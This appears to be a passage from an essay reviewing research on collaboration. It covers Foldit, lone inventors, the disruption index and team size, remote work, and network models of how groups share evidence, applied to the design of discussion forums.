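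But the score was only an approximation. When the researchers later asked players to design new proteins, some early designs scored well but looked unrealistic to experts, so the researchers revised the game. Koepnick and colleagues then made 146 of the players' designs in the laboratory, and 56 folded stably (*De novo protein design by citizen scientists*, 2019).

AI programs such as AlphaFold now do most of the prediction work, but Foldit is still a good example of how a score can coordinate people who don't understand the whole problem. Forum votes are also a kind of score, but Foldit's designers could compare their score with real proteins and correct it.

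### Lone inventors

Singh and Fleming's *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* (2010) examined whether the best ideas come from people working together or alone, which neither InnoCentive nor Foldit shows. The study used more than half a million patents and counted the most heavily cited as breakthroughs. People working alone produced more failures and fewer breakthroughs than teams did. Singh and Fleming suggest that collaborators weed out one another's bad ideas and have more ideas to combine.

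This is evidence against the idea of the solitary genius, but it may not apply equally to every kind of problem. *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions* (Chan, Mihm and Sosa, 2020) compared ordinary patents, which protect how a thing works, with design patents, which protect how it looks. The study used more than a million US patents, according to Goizueta Business School's *Innovation*. Lone inventors were at a disadvantage in ordinary patents but not in design patents. The researchers suspected this was because a design is hard to divide into parts. They then compared ordinary inventions that were easier or harder to divide, and found that working alone was relatively better for the harder ones, because teams had more difficulty coordinating.

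Chan and colleagues also found that lone inventors benefited more than teams from past collaboration. On inventions that were hard to divide, lone inventors with this experience could outperform teams. Maynard, who worked separately on prime gaps after reading the Polymath8 posts, loosely fits this pattern.

Of all the patent research, this study is the most relevant to conceptual problems, which are also hard to divide. It suggests that a forum may be more useful for learning from others before working alone than for solving the problem together. But inventors choose whether to work alone, and those who do may differ from the rest in ways that patent records don't show. Designing a chair or a phone case is also very different from defining agency.

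### Do small teams disrupt?

The best-known study of team size seems to favour small groups much more strongly. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) concluded that small teams open new directions while large ones develop existing ideas. The version published in *Nature* in 2019, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, covers more than 65 million papers, patents and software products.

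Its central measure, the disruption index, rests on how later papers cite a given paper. Let *F* be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both the paper and at least one reference, and *R* the number that cite a reference but not the paper. The index is

*D* = (*F* − *B*)/(*F* + *B* + *R*)

If *F* = 30, *B* = 10 and *R* = 60, then *D* = 20/100 = 0.2. A high value is supposed to mean that the paper has displaced the work it built on.

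Solo authors were about as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, but 72 percent more likely to write one that was highly disruptive by this measure. Nearly two thirds of the overall effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans concluded that funders should back "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts".

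The index depends heavily on the length of a paper's reference list. Suppose the paper in the example also cites a famous article, and 1,900 further papers cite that article but not the paper. *R* rises from 60 to 1,960, and *D* falls from 0.2 to 20/2,000 = 0.01, although the research is the same. If 10 of the 30 papers counted in *F* also cite the famous article, they move to *B*, and *D* falls to zero. Larger teams tend to cite more references, so the index can make their work look less disruptive for that reason alone.

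Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, adjusted for the numbers of references and citations in 7.8 million articles. Larger teams then scored slightly higher on the index, but the difference between teams of 2 and teams of 25 was only 0.09 of a standard deviation. They also pointed out that the original study mostly ranked papers by percentile. Most papers have an index close to zero, so a tiny change can move a paper far up or down the ranking.

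Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, objected that Petersen and colleagues had counted only citations from the first five years. Work by small teams often takes longer to attract attention. When Lin, Li and Wu made the same adjustments but counted citations over ten years or more, the advantage of small teams returned.

The newest study, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026), undermines that defence. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were as short as those of solo authors. Larger teams then scored as more disruptive, whether the researchers counted citations over 2 years, 30 years or without limit. Huang and Xie also proposed an index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. Across 47 million papers, its mean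 rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

To validate the new index, Huang and Xie compared papers that had won recognition, such as a Nobel Prize, with ordinary papers. Across six sets of such papers, the recognised paper scored higher 94 to 98 percent of the time with the new index and 26 to 79 percent of the time with the old one. These results are a serious problem for the old index but do not conclusively support the new one. A heavily cited paper will usually have more citations than most of its references, so the new index may partly measure fame. That could favour larger teams, whose papers are cited more. Deleting references also changes which earlier works a paper appears to build on. The researchers do not claim that adding an author makes research more disruptive.

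The 2019 result is therefore no longer a good reason to keep a forum's working group small, though it is too early to enlarge the group because of the new one. Both results also measure team size by counting authors, which leaves out most people in the open part of a forum. Tao's proof of the Erdős discrepancy conjecture, for example, counts as one person's work although it drew on Polymath5. According to Lin, Li and Wu, the original researchers checked 1,502 theoretical articles separately and found the same advantage for small teams. Those articles are the closest their data come to conceptual work, but the check used the same disputed index.

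### Distance

Participants in an open forum rarely meet, and some research suggests that this matters most at the conceptual stage. Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, analysed 20 million papers and 4 million patents. The share of papers with a positive disruption index fell from 28 percent when all authors were in the same city to 22 percent when they were more than 600 kilometres apart. After adjustments for field, period, team size and other differences, the share fell only from 20.4 to 19.5 percent. Even this smaller drop may be an overestimate, because Petersen and colleagues note that the adjustments left out the numbers of references and citations.

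More useful evidence comes from 89,575 papers that state what each author did. The same scientists helped conceive the research 63 percent of the time when they worked with people in their own city, but 51 percent of the time when they worked remotely. How often they performed experiments hardly changed. This result does not depend on the disruption index. The difference may still reflect why people join remote teams, since a laboratory often brings in a distant specialist to run one technique after someone else has designed the study.

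The effect may also be weaker now than it was. Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Disrupting Science*, compared teams before and after their members stopped working at the same institution. On average over sixty years, separation lowered a team's chance of producing disruptive work by about 2 percentage points, from roughly 10 percent. In the 2010s the effect faded and then became positive. Chen and colleagues credit better tools for remote work, and found that separation did less harm where broadband was better. These results also rely on the disruption index, and the teams consist of coauthors who already knew one another. Strangers in a public thread have the disadvantage of less shared background, but the advantage of a written record of how an idea began.

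### Sharing everything at once

An open forum also lets everyone see every idea immediately, as Gowers wanted. But if everyone sees the same early evidence, the group may drop a good idea because its first few results happened to be poor.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this danger in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In his model, researchers repeatedly use whichever of two methods currently looks better to them, see how well it worked, and share the result with the people they are connected to.

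Suppose four researchers, Ann, Ben, Cem and Dan, know that method A works half the time. Method B works 60 percent of the time, but they don't know this, and each starts as though they had seen it work in three trials out of five. B looks better, so each tries it twice. Ann has two failures, and the others have one success and one failure each.

If everyone shares everything, each person adds three successes in eight trials to what they started with. If they sit in a ring and share only with their neighbours, Cem doesn't hear about Ann's failures.

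| Researcher | Own trials of B | Estimate for B if everyone shares | Estimate for B in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 of 2 | 6/13, or 46% | 5/11, or 45% |
| Ben | 1 of 2 | 6/13, or 46% | 5/11, or 45% |
| Cem | 1 of 2 | 6/13, or 46% | 6/11, or 55% |
| Dan | 1 of 2 | 6/13, or 46% | 5/11, or 45% |

The fully connected group switches to A. Nobody tries B again, so no new evidence can correct the mistake. In the ring, Cem keeps using B. If B works twice for him in the next round, Ben and Dan raise their estimates to 7/13, or 54 percent, and return to it. Over all possible results of the first round, the connected group abandons B about 17 percent of the time and the ring about 5 percent. The ring's disadvantage is that news of successes also spreads more slowly.

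The effect depends on evidence being scarce. If each researcher in the example tried B 100 times instead of twice, the connected group would abandon it in the first round less than once in ten thousand times. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that limiting communication helped only when the problem was hard, for instance because the methods differed little or the group was small and had few data. Zollman later showed that stubbornness can also protect a good idea, because some people keep working on it after the others have given up. But the researchers in his model did badly when they were both stubborn and poorly connected.

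### What happens with real people

In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), Lazer and Friedman simulated a harder search. Each of 100 agents had a solution made up of many yes-or-no choices, and the value of one choice depended on others. If a neighbour had a better solution, the agent copied it. Otherwise, the agent tried a small change to its own solution and kept any improvement. Well-connected groups did better at first but worse in the long run, because everyone had copied the same fairly good solution and no small change could improve it.

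In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) tested the idea on people. In 256 online games, groups of 16 searched a hidden landscape for the best place to drill for oil, and each player could see the choices and scores of certain others. The landscape had one high peak that was easy to miss, which should have favoured slow communication, but the well-connected groups did better.

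The two results conflict less than they seem to. Lazer and Friedman's simulated agents copied by a fixed rule, whereas Mason and Watts found that people's decisions about when to copy and when to explore depended on the network and the payoffs. The experiment is better evidence about how people behave. But its games were short, and well-connected groups also led early in the simulation, so it doesn't rule out premature agreement in a discussion that lasts for years.

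Participants in all of these studies also get feedback that doesn't depend on other people's opinions. For example, a player who drills in a new place learns at once how much oil is there. Conceptual discussions usually lack such feedback, so someone who proposes a new definition mainly learns what other people think of it. If those people have already agreed on another approach, their reaction partly reflects that agreement. The risk of settling too early may therefore be greater on a forum than in the models, though no experiment has measured this.

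In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) studied something closer to building theories, giving groups of 16 people a mystery to solve from scattered clues. People in groups with tightly knit clusters gathered more varied facts but proposed less varied theories. This suggests that close contact helps more with collecting references and counterexamples than with finding a new definition. However, the mystery had a known answer, unlike most conceptual problems.

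A group may be able to get the benefits of both independent work and communication by alternating between them. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) asked groups of three to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Some people always saw their partners' routes, some never did, and some saw them only at intervals. Groups with intermittent contact found the best route about as often as people who worked separately, and their average route was about as good as that of groups in constant contact. A forum could imitate this by having members work privately for a few weeks and then post everything together. ARC's 2022 contest was roughly like this, but it ended when ARC published the results, so entrants had no second round to build on one another's ideas.
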